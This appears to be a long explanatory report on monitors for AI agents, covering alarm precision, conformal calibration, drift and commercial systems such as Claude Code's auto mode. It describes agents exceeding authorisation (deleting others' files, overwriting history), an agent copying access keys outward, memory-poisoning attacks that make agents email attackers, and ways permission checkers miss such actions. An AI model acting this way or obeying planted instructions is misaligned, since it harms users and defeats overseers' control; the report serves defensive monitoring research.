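The other agents also rarely consulted the forecaster on household tasks, doing so in at most 16 per cent of runs, while all four consulted it in 25 to 47 per cent of runs on digital tasks. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also found that agents, especially larger or more capable ones, were reluctant to use such forecasts. The agents it tested often misused the forecasts they did get. An agent may treat a forecast of no risk as permission. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent filed a compliance report after the forecaster found no violation, but the benchmark recorded a breach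 of its access rules.

The forecasts themselves were also unreliable beyond the next action, as Zhao and colleagues' tests on recorded runs showed.

### What corrupted forecasts reveal

Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in the gate condition to test whether agents used their content. For example, if an agent is about to publish a report that contains personal details, the normal forecast warns of the disclosure and recommends removing them. In four altered versions, the researchers deleted the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text, replaced it with filler, or garbled its key words.

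Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 with irrelevant text, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. A useful explanation seems to matter more for finishing the task than for avoiding violations, at least for this agent. For Gemini, three of the altered versions lowered both scores.

All four versions kept the forecaster's original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block the right actions even when the agent got no sensible explanation. These results therefore don't show that the forecasts were useless.

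A fifth version reversed the gate, so that it blocked actions forecast to be safe and allowed those forecast to be risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, while its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Most proposed actions are safe, so the reversed gate stopped most of the work and left the agents few chances to break rules. Some of an ordinary gate's safety gain may also come from blocking work. A gate that blocked actions at random, as often as the ordinary one, would help to measure how much, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test one.

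Another experiment replaced the forecast with the result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but made almost no difference for Qwen and GLM. Knowing what the next action will do doesn't ensure that the agent chooses well afterwards. In a simulated household run with normal forecasts, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water near a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off. The simulator didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the forecaster rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the gate allowed it.

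### Why the two studies differ

ProbGuard helped more consistently, and the type of task can't fully explain this because Zhao and colleagues also tested household agents. How the warning reached the agent is a more important difference. The agent in the ProbGuard tests received every alert automatically, while Zhao and colleagues' agents got advice only if they asked for it, so the poor results for advice are little evidence of how well unsolicited warnings work. The gate delivered feedback automatically, but it also prevented the agent from acting until a proposal passed.

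The forecasters also had different information. ProbGuard learned from 30 runs of the same agent on the same task, and an expert had already selected the relevant facts. If one of its three facts was whether the stove was lit, it could not miss a lit stove. Zhao and colleagues' forecaster had to recognise the danger in a longer description. It usually ran on the same model as the agent, so it may have missed the same dangers as the agent.

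The studies also had different starting points and measures, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues counted unsafe runs, which made up 41 per cent of the total without a monitor, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues used a graded safety score for digital work and counted safe successes in household tasks.

ProbGuard's approach suits an agent that repeats a few tasks with known dangers. For the invoice agent, an expert could track whether a manager has approved the payment and whether the bank details have changed. An agent that gets a new kind of task every day would need new facts to track and new practice runs each time. A language model can forecast without either, but its forecasts have so far been a less dependable basis for intervening.

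## Why are so many alarms false?

When bad runs are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it flags only a small share of good runs, because that small share can still outnumber the bad runs it catches. Long runs make this worse because they give the monitor more chances to make a mistake. Some harmless runs also leave the same record as harmful ones, so no threshold can separate them.

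### Precision and the base rate

Let b be the base rate, R the monitor's recall and F its false-positive rate. Among N runs, the monitor flags R × b × N bad runs and F × (1 − b) × N good ones. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives its precision:

precision = R b / (R b + F (1 − b))

The SafetyDrift monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori flagged 94.7 per cent of violating runs and 11.8 per cent of safe ones. More than half of its test runs contained a violation, so 90 per cent of its alarms were correct. The table shows what would happen among 100,000 runs if violations were rarer but the monitor still flagged the same percentages of violating and safe runs.

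| Share of runs that are bad | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 47,350 | 5,900 | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,470 | 10,620 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 947 | 11,682 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 11,788 | 0.8% |

Between the last two rows, the number of correct alarms falls by a factor of ten, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all runs are good in both.

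The same formula also gives the odds that an alarm is correct:

odds = (R / F) × b / (1 − b)

Here R / F is about 8, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by about eight. If those odds start at 1 to 999, they rise to about 8 to 999, which means about 124 false alarms for every correct one. For half of all alarms to be correct at this base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 11.8 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught every violation but still flagged 11.8 per cent of good runs would have a precision of only 0.84 per cent.

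Few tests are large enough to show that a monitor has such a low false-positive rate. Dhodapkar and Pishori had only 34 safe runs, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for their false-positive rate is 5 to 27 per cent. At a base rate of 1 in 100, precision could therefore be from 3 to 16 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, researchers would need about 3,000 safe runs without a false alarm.

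A monitor with low precision can still be useful. At a base rate of 1 in 100, this one would flag about an eighth of all runs, and those would include 95 per cent of the violations, so a reviewer could find most violations by reading only the flagged runs. False alarms do more damage when each one blocks a payment or interrupts a manager.

### Lessons from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers knew long before language-model agents existed that when intrusions are rare, even a detector that seldom flags normal activity can produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one normal record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged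 one in 1,000, only 2 per cent would be.

Axelsson assumed that a security officer could cope if half the alarms were false, but thought this was optimistic. Studies of people who supervise power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. At the time, nobody had run such experiments with people who monitor computer intrusions.

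Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why companies rarely used learned anomaly detectors despite years of research. They argued that finding attacks is unlike the tasks machine learning does well. If an online shop recommends the wrong book, it loses very little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be very expensive. Normal network traffic also varies more than people expect, and a detector may flag something as unusual without showing the analyst whether it matters.

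Agent monitors have the same problem in tests. Abbasi and colleagues found that when 2 per cent of runs were attacks, a GRU with an area under the ROC curve of 0.936 had a precision of only 24 per cent. A logistic regression with an area of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6 per cent, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

Precision depended just as much on which good runs were in the test. For the logistic regression, it was 11.7 per cent when all the good runs were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when all were hard to tell from attacks. A company would therefore need to know how common attacks are and how similar its ordinary work is to an attack.

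*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports precision of 97 to 99 per cent in a test where 87 per cent of runs failed. The main threshold allowed a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, if only 1 per cent of runs failed, precision could not exceed about 9 per cent, even with perfect recall. The paper recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alarms the staff can handle.

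### False alarms add up over a run

Many monitors score each step and raise an alarm as soon as one score passes the threshold. If a monitor wrongly flags a share s of good steps, and its errors are independent, then in runs of n steps

share of good runs flagged = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If the monitor flags s = 5 per cent of good steps and a run has n = 23 steps, it flags 69 per cent of good runs. To flag only 1 per cent of good runs, it could flag only about one good step in 2,300.

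Errors are rarely independent, because one harmless oddity can affect several steps. When the invoice agent handles its first bill in Norwegian kroner, the currency converter, the second request for approval and the unfamiliar bank may all look suspicious. That run then gets three false alarms, while many others get none. In general,

share of good runs flagged = average false alarms per good run / average false alarms per flagged good run

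With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per step, a good run of 23 steps gets an average of 1.15 false alarms. If false alarms are independent, each flagged run has about 1.7 of them on average, and the monitor flags 69 per cent of good runs, as stated above. If they cluster so that each flagged run has an average of four, the monitor flags only 29 per cent of good runs.

Even with clustering, the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm can be high. Raghav set a probe's threshold to flag 5 per cent of ordinary steps, and stopping the agent at the first alarm would have ended most of the harmless runs.

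Language models that check runs as they unfold can also raise many false alarms. *AgentForesight* (2026) compares several on teams of agents. Among models given only instructions, the share of safe runs flagged ranged from 43 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 98 per cent for the worst model, and GPT-4.1 flagged 86 per cent. A model with seven billion weights, trained for this job, flagged 2.4 per cent of safe runs and found the right step in 60 per cent of unsafe ones. Training may have taught it which oddities are normal in this kind of work, and some of that knowledge might not carry over to other agents.

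### StepShield and the timing of alarms

An alarm that is false when raised can still count as a success if the agent happens to do something wrong later. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates such alarms from correct ones.

The researchers began with 127 patterns of misconduct by coding agents, drawn from incidents they had observed at companies and from public security records. In one incident, an agent copied access keys to an outside address while moving data between systems. GPT-4o and Claude 3 then wrote pairs of runs. In each pair, the agent does a task properly in one run and starts to misbehave at a chosen step of the same task in the other. The full collection has 9,429 runs, and the main test used 108 good and 108 bad ones, based on patterns that the researchers had not used while developing their monitors.

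Let s_r be the first bad step in a run and s_d the step at which the monitor raises its first alarm. The early intervention rate is

EIR = (bad runs with s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3) / (all bad runs with an alarm)

An alarm before s_r gets no credit. This rule is reasonable here because the language models followed instructions to misbehave at a certain step, and the researchers checked that earlier steps contained no violation. The rule would be too strict for a real agent whose earlier steps gave some sign of the coming violation.

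The table gives the results in per cent. Multiplying recall by EIR gives the share of all bad runs caught in time. The last column applies if 8.1 per cent of runs are bad, as in the researchers' larger test collection.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | EIR | Caught in time | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1 | 77.8 | 23 | 20 | 9 |
| 23 types of behavioural rule | 24.1 | 25.0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
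| LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4 | 5.6 | 89 | 85 | 60 |
| Text patterns, then the judge | 75.9 | 44.4 | 40 | 30 | 13 |

The text patterns look for suspicious strings, many of which also occur in ordinary code. They flagged 86 per cent of bad runs but also 78 per cent of good ones, so an alarm is very weak evidence that a run is bad. Judged by recall alone, the patterns would have looked like a fairly good monitor. The first alarm came an average of five steps before the first bad step, but this timing was no better than chance, since alarms at random steps would have had an EIR of 24 per cent.

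The judge was far better, but its precision would be only 1.7 per cent at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A judge that used OpenAI's o4-mini flagged one of the 108 good runs and had a recall of 88 per cent. Its precision would be about 9 per cent at the same base rate, though an estimate based on a single false alarm is very uncertain.

The false-positive rates were very different in a larger set of 1,278 runs. The text patterns flagged 18.6 per cent of good runs and the GPT-4.1-mini judge flagged 36.4 per cent, so the judge now had the higher rate. Felicia and colleagues explain that these good runs came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns, which made the runs easy for the patterns and hard for the judge. This doesn't explain why the judge's recall also fell, from 95 to 62 per cent. The judge's earlier false-positive rate of 5.6 per cent is therefore a poor guide to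 how it would do on a company's own runs, which would also be messier than text written by a language model.

### Good and bad runs with the same record

Some false alarms remain however carefully engineers set the threshold. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies attacks that plant a false instruction in an agent's long-term memory. The instruction might tell the agent to copy reports to an outside address. Days later, the agent finds the instruction while looking something up and emails the attacker.

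Leong trained a set of decision trees on the sequence of tool calls in attack runs. The trees separated successful attacks from failed ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, which fell to 0.91 when related runs were kept together in either the training set or the test set. Every run had a poisoned memory, so these figures don't measure how the trees would perform on ordinary work.

Leong then tested the detector on 4,160 harmless runs by 13 models. The agents had to email their team, using stored facts such as meeting times and project deadlines. The detector flagged every run in which the agent read its memory before sending an email, and no others. Its false-positive rate was 24.7 per cent when reading the memory was optional and 57.6 per cent when it was compulsory. With a recall of 98 per cent, its precision would be at most 3.85 per cent at a base rate of 1 in 100, and at most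 0.4 per cent at 1 in 1,000.

The detector had learned a real feature of the attack, since an agent must read its memory to follow an instruction there. But careful agents also read their memory before they act. Models that habitually did so had false-positive rates of 76 to 100 per cent, while models that sent emails without checking their memory had a rate of zero. Reading memory before emailing also didn't show that an attack had succeeded. In a separate test of 20 attacked runs per model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini always read the planted instruction before emailing but never sent anything to the attacker.

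*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a similar problem in finding AI agents that employees run on company computers without permission. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary programs, including those that install software packages. Canale and Soulis therefore gave agents a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI.

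Two rules that used only a program's processes and connections flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the five repetitions. The experiment covered only 24 programs on one workstation, so it can't show which detector would work best in a company. It also tested the detection of agents rather than misconduct, but it shows that identifying the remote service can separate programs that otherwise behave identically.

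The general argument doesn't depend on the type of monitor. Suppose 1,000 runs have exactly the same record and two of them are harmful. A monitor that reads only this record gives all 1,000 the same score, so it has to flag all of them or none. If it flags them, its precision on these runs is 0.2 per cent, and changing the threshold can't improve that. More generally, for any monitor,

R − F ≤ ½ Σ_x |P(x | bad) − P(x | good)|

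where the sum runs over all possible records x. If good and bad runs produce every record equally often, the right-hand side is zero, and the monitor can do no better than flagging runs at random. A larger neural network reading the same record is subject to the same limit.

More context can raise the limit if it differs between good and bad runs. Leong's detector had data on which tools the agent used, but not on who received the email or what it said. Leong then tried a rule that flags any email to someone outside the company, and it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to clients, suppliers and auditors. When the rule also required the agent to have read its memory first, it still flagged 58 of them, or 45 per cent. A monitor might do better with data on who had written the stored instruction, or whether the user had asked for the email, but Leong didn't test one. Sometimes the information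 that would separate good runs from bad ones doesn't exist yet. In *PreAct-Bench*, for example, honest and dishonest plans can look alike until the first openly wrong step.

### Conformal calibration

A company can at least control how many good runs it flags. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using n good runs that engineers kept out of training. For each of these runs, they record the highest anomaly score of any step. A new run whose highest score is M then gets the value

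p = (1 + number of calibration runs with a highest score of at least M) / (n + 1)

and the monitor raises an alarm if p is no greater than a chosen limit α. With 99 calibration runs and α = 5 per cent, it flags a new run if at most four of the 99 scored as high.

The guarantee comes from ranking the runs by anomaly score. If the new run is good and comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 5 per cent chance of landing in the top five. This holds for any anomaly score, even a bad one, and for any distribution of scores.

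Using one score per run also deals with false alarms that accumulate across steps. Steps within a run depend on each other, so engineers can't treat them as independent samples. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calibrates on whole runs and limits the chance that a successful run triggers any false alarm.

With n runs, p can't be smaller than 1 / (n + 1), so low limits need many runs. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, gives a minimum of 19 runs for a limit of 5 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent needs 99 runs, and a limit of 0.1 per cent needs 999. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the limit has to be roughly 0.1 per cent for an alarm to be as likely to be true as false.

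The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples. With 99 runs and a limit of 5 per cent, the actual false-positive rate at a particular company would usually be between 2 and 10 per cent. The guarantee also doesn't cover recall, because a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any limit. Huang and colleagues calibrated 48 versions of PrefixGuard's readable automaton to flag at most 10 per cent of successful runs, and 25 of them raised no alarms in the test.

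Precision can still be low even when the false-positive rate is exactly as promised. At a rate of 5 per cent and a base rate of 1 in 100, it can't exceed 17 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure addresses this by limiting the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *GridAnchor* (2026) uses it to check claims made by agents that manage electricity grids. The procedure sorts the p values of m runs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which

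p_(k) ≤ q k / m

and flags the k runs with the lowest values, where q is the permitted share of false alarms.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 runs a day, accepts that half its alarms may be false, and has one bad run. For the bad run to be the only one flagged, its p-value must be at most 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.0005. That requires at least 1,999 calibration runs, and with exactly that many, the bad run must score higher than all of them. The procedure therefore avoids false alarms by flagging a run only when the evidence is very strong, but it can't make a weak anomaly score more informative.

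### Separate baselines for each task

A single threshold can produce very different false alarm rates for different tasks. Suppose an agent handles 900 invoices and 100 travel bookings, all of them harmless, and the monitor flags 5 per cent overall. Bookings vary more, so the 50 false alarms might come from 40 bookings and 10 invoices. The travel department would soon ignore the monitor, while an odd invoice could pass because the shared threshold is too high for invoices. With separate baselines and thresholds, each set to flag 5 per cent, the monitor would flag about 45 invoices and 5 bookings. The total stays the same, but the invoice threshold is lower, so the monitor can catch more invoice fraud.

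Knowing the task also helps to interpret an alarm, because the base rate of real problems can differ greatly between tasks, as it did between SafetyDrift's communication and debugging tasks. Alarms from the same monitor, with the same error rates, might therefore deserve much more attention in one department than in another.

But each separate baseline needs its own calibration runs. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate thresholds for different types of information in a tool call. With five examples of a type, the lowest error rate it can guarantee is 16.7 per cent, so it pools rare types, such as credentials, with other high-risk ones. A company with 40 kinds of task would need almost 4,000 good runs to guarantee a false-positive rate of 1 per cent for each kind. New kinds of task start with no runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which deals with robots, calibrates on familiar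 tasks and states that the guarantee is only approximate on unfamiliar ones.

### Second reviews and pooled evidence

A second monitor can check the runs that the first one flags. If the two make independent errors, their effects on the odds multiply:

odds = (R₁ / F₁) × (R₂ / F₂) × b / (1 − b)

Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, ten of them bad, and uses a monitor with SafetyDrift's error rates. The monitor would raise about 1,190 alarms, which would take 99 hours to check at five minutes each. Suppose a second monitor then screens the flagged runs, keeping 90 per cent of the bad ones and 5 per cent of the good ones. That would leave about 67 alarms, which would take under six hours to check. Precision would rise from 0.8 to nearly 13 per cent, while recall would fall from 95 to 85 per cent. Anthropic's two-stage scan of its transcripts used the same approach.

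The calculation is too optimistic when both monitors make the same mistakes. Leong had recommended using the memory detector as a first filter and then checking the recipient, but withdrew this advice after the combination flagged 45 per cent of legitimate external emails. A second check of the text didn't solve Raghav's problem either. A useful second stage needs information that the first one lacked, or at least a better way of interpreting the same information.

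How a monitor divides work between its detectors also affects the number of false alarms. StepShield's combined monitor sent only uncertain steps to the LLM judge, about a quarter of the total, and let the text patterns decide the rest. This saved money, but the patterns could raise alarms without the judge's agreement, which led to a false-positive rate of 44 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for the judge alone. If the judge had reviewed every alarm from the patterns, it could have rejected many of the false ones, though it would still have missed any bad run that the patterns cleared.

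A company can also wait for several pieces of evidence before it acts. For example, if someone tampers with a supplier's record, every payment to that supplier becomes suspect. If the odds of tampering start at 1 to 999 and each alarm multiplies them by eight, one alarm gives a probability of 0.8 per cent. Two alarms on separate payments give 6 per cent, three give 34 per cent and four give 80 per cent. Any payment without an alarm would lower the probability.

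Pooling alarms works only if the false alarms are independent. If the supplier invoices in kroner, the monitor may flag every payment for that same harmless reason, and the fourth alarm adds almost no evidence to the first. Waiting for several alarms also lets the early payments go through, so pooling suits slow or repeated misconduct better than a single large theft.

### Drift and retraining

A threshold that works well at first may produce many false alarms later if the agent changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, notes that worn hardware, drifting sensors or new operators can break the conformal guarantee, because new runs no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

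In Leong's experiments, a single new tool greatly changed a language-model agent's behaviour. When GPT-4.1 had to look up each stored fact by its exact name, it never read its memory before sending a harmless email. With a tool that let it search its memory, it read its memory first in 33 of 40 harmless runs. A rule that flags any memory read before an email would have gone from no false alarms to flagging 82.5 per cent of these runs.

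The usual remedy is to collect new good runs and recalibrate, or to retrain the whole baseline if the old scores are now meaningless. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* found that one type of fixed threshold exceeded its permitted error rate as the mix of tool calls changed, while recalibrated thresholds remained stable. Fixed thresholds set separately for each type of information also stayed within their limit at all nine stages of the change, so separate baselines can partly protect against drift. The paper suggests measuring how far the mix has moved and recalibrating before the old threshold fails. The original guarantee no longer applies when the agent uses entirely new tools, even if the error rates happen to stay low.

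Frequent retraining creates more chances for misconduct to be included in the baseline, and Axelsson warns that an attacker might deliberately train a system to accept misconduct this way. Collecting and checking new runs also takes time. An agent that completes 100 runs a day needs ten days to produce the 999 good runs required for a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If its developer updates the model every month, the company has no valid threshold for that rate about a third of the time.

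## How are these monitors used in practice?

The monitors that Google and Anthropic offer their customers run a quick check on a large number of sessions or actions, then use a language model to examine the flagged ones more closely. Anthropic has published error rates for its monitor, which judges actions against rules, but Google's documentation gives none for its anomaly detector.

### One run through Google's service

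Google's Agent Anomaly Detection reads the records of agents that companies run on Google's cloud. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it was in private preview in September 2026, and gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool that lists items in stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This is an unusual way to use the tool, even though the run may contain no errors and break no explicit rule.

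Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of analysis. First, statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan the traffic for outliers. In this run, the number of calls would probably stand out. Second, a language model reviews the flagged session and produces a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments. Here the starting points would be 0, 100, 200 and so on, a sign that the agent was working through the list and wasn't stuck in a loop. The same calls could come from a warehouse manager taking stock or a competitor copying the catalogue, so whether they are a problem depends on who asked for them and why.

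If the service reports the run, the finding goes to Google's console for security teams with a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. Google Cloud also gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 1. Unless somebody has checked the scores against real cases, a customer cannot assume that nine in ten alarms with a score of 0.9 are correct. The score also does not show how many bad runs the service missed. To estimate how often the alarms are wrong and how many bad runs are missed, a customer would have to review the alarms and read a random sample of sessions that raised none. Google says it is working on letting customers write their own detectors in plain language and test them on past traffic.

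### Amazon's advice on isolating agents

In *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends a separate baseline for each agent. A customer-support agent's baseline might cover how many emails it sends and how often it retrieves different customers' records, while a coding agent's might cover the commands it runs. AWS also suggests scoring the quality of the agent's work, because a sudden drop may reveal a change before the other measurements do.

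When an anomaly is severe enough, software should isolate the agent within minutes without waiting for a person. It first saves a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators. It then withdraws the agent's credentials, since an agent that has only been stopped could restart with the same permissions. Finally, it notifies systems that depend on the agent so they can switch to a safe alternative. AWS advises requiring approval from several people before the agent returns, and testing the whole procedure every quarter.

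AWS offers this as guidance and gives no results showing how well it works. False alarms could make automatic isolation disruptive. If a company checked 200 healthy agents every hour, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per check, it would wrongly isolate about five agents a day and interrupt any work that depended on them.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier makes the decision for them. It checks each proposed action against a set of rules and the user's request, so it can block a deletion that looks ordinary if the user didn't authorise it. The classifier isn't strictly an anomaly detector, because it has no baseline of normal behaviour.

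Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. Claude Code can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because the user can review those changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage checks the same record again, with reasoning before the decision. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

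| Test data | Error | After first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Among 10,000 harmless calls, the second stage would cut false blocks from 850 to 40. But it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped, raising the miss rate on the real cases to 17 per cent, or about nine of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 8 and 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

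In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to the code, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

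*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that the classifier blocked at least one call in about 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. However, the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct, because a classifier that wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of calls, independently of one another, would also block at least one call in about 10 per cent of harmless sessions of about 26 calls.

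### Comparing the classifier with people

A classifier that misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions may still catch more of them than a tired user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers approved or rejected commands during a coding session. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of them early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance didn't change with session length.

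This is good evidence that people who have to approve a long series of commands review them badly. It is weaker evidence about developers protecting their own work, because the testers used an artificial environment and had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected in this experiment.

Anthropic then compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as before, but users choose the mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

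Outside companies also tested the classifier with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. However, such attempts succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average even without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works.

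### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

The classifier did much worse when requests were ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact limits of the task were not. Auto mode failed to stop 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It let through 115 of 142 such actions and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

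Some of these misses occurred because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier. The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions were such edits. Among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32 per cent of the authorised ones.

Differences in study design explain much of the gap between 17 and 81 per cent. Anthropic collected overeager actions from its employees' real work, while Ji and colleagues wrote requests to make permitted and forbidden targets easy to confuse. The 81 per cent therefore shows that the 17 per cent doesn't apply to every kind of work, but it doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in everyday use.

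*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of three coding agents, counting only actions that reached each agent's permission checker. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. OpenAI Codex's checker approved 78 of 84 unauthorised actions, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35.

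The researchers found that 132 of these 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier tool calls. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose files it could delete. The benchmark allowed only the user's own, but the agent proposed deleting another person's, and the checker approved. Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67 to 8 per cent and its false-positive rate from 42 to 2 per cent. (The 67 per cent comes from a repeat of the original test, in which the checker missed 16 of the 24 actions instead of 13, so its decisions vary from one attempt to the next.)

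Much of the high miss rate therefore comes from missing information. But Anthropic instructs Claude Code's checker to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it should have blocked many of these actions even though the limits were unstated.

Clear limits also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran the complete tasks with the limits included, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. For work like this, writing better instructions may help more than improving the monitor. However, the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and ordinary users would probably leave some out.

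### New agents and changed models

A monitor that depends on past behaviour has little data to use when an agent is new. Boomi's *Detecting anomalies* describes a commercial monitor that uses a 30-day baseline to calculate the normal range for measurements such as response time and number of calls. Google's service can't enrol an agent that hasn't produced any records yet. A company could use a similar agent's baseline, but AWS warns that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed problems.

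Rules don't require data from past runs, so a company can use them from the first day. For the invoice agent, the company could require approval for every payment and have people review the early runs, then add an anomaly detector once there are enough good runs to train it. Those reviews would also help keep misconduct out of the baseline.

Updating an agent's model can suddenly make its old baseline unreliable, and updating the monitor's own model can cause trouble too. Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's checker, Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The number of authorised actions blocked in one set of 224 rose from 23 to 134, while misses in another set fell from 10 of 24 to one. The new model had refused to answer all 197 requests for a second-stage decision, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, so the drop in misses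 was not a sign of better judgement. A company could catch such a change by testing each update on a fixed set of harmless and harmful actions before using it.

### Privacy of the records

A detailed record helps a monitor interpret an agent's actions, but it also creates another copy of whatever the agent has read. Google's service requires the full text of prompts and responses, which for an accounts agent might include bank details, salaries and private remarks in emails. It also currently works only with records stored in the United States, which could rule it out for companies that have to keep their data elsewhere.

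Companies can limit access to the records and delete them after a set time, but early deletion leaves less evidence for investigators and fewer runs for training. They can also collect less text. For example, auto mode's classifier doesn't read tool results, though tool calls can contain private data too. When Anthropic compared real sessions, it used only those from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis.

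### Cost and delay

Layered review saves money because a cheap first layer selects a small share of the runs for an expensive language model to read. At 2 cents per run, a company with 100,000 runs a day would pay $2,000 a day for the language model to read them all. If the first layer flagged 2 per cent of them, the language model would cost $40 a day.

The saving limits the system's recall, because the language model never checks the bad runs that the first layer misses. If the first layer flags 70 per cent of bad runs, the system's recall can't exceed 70 per cent, even with a perfect language model.

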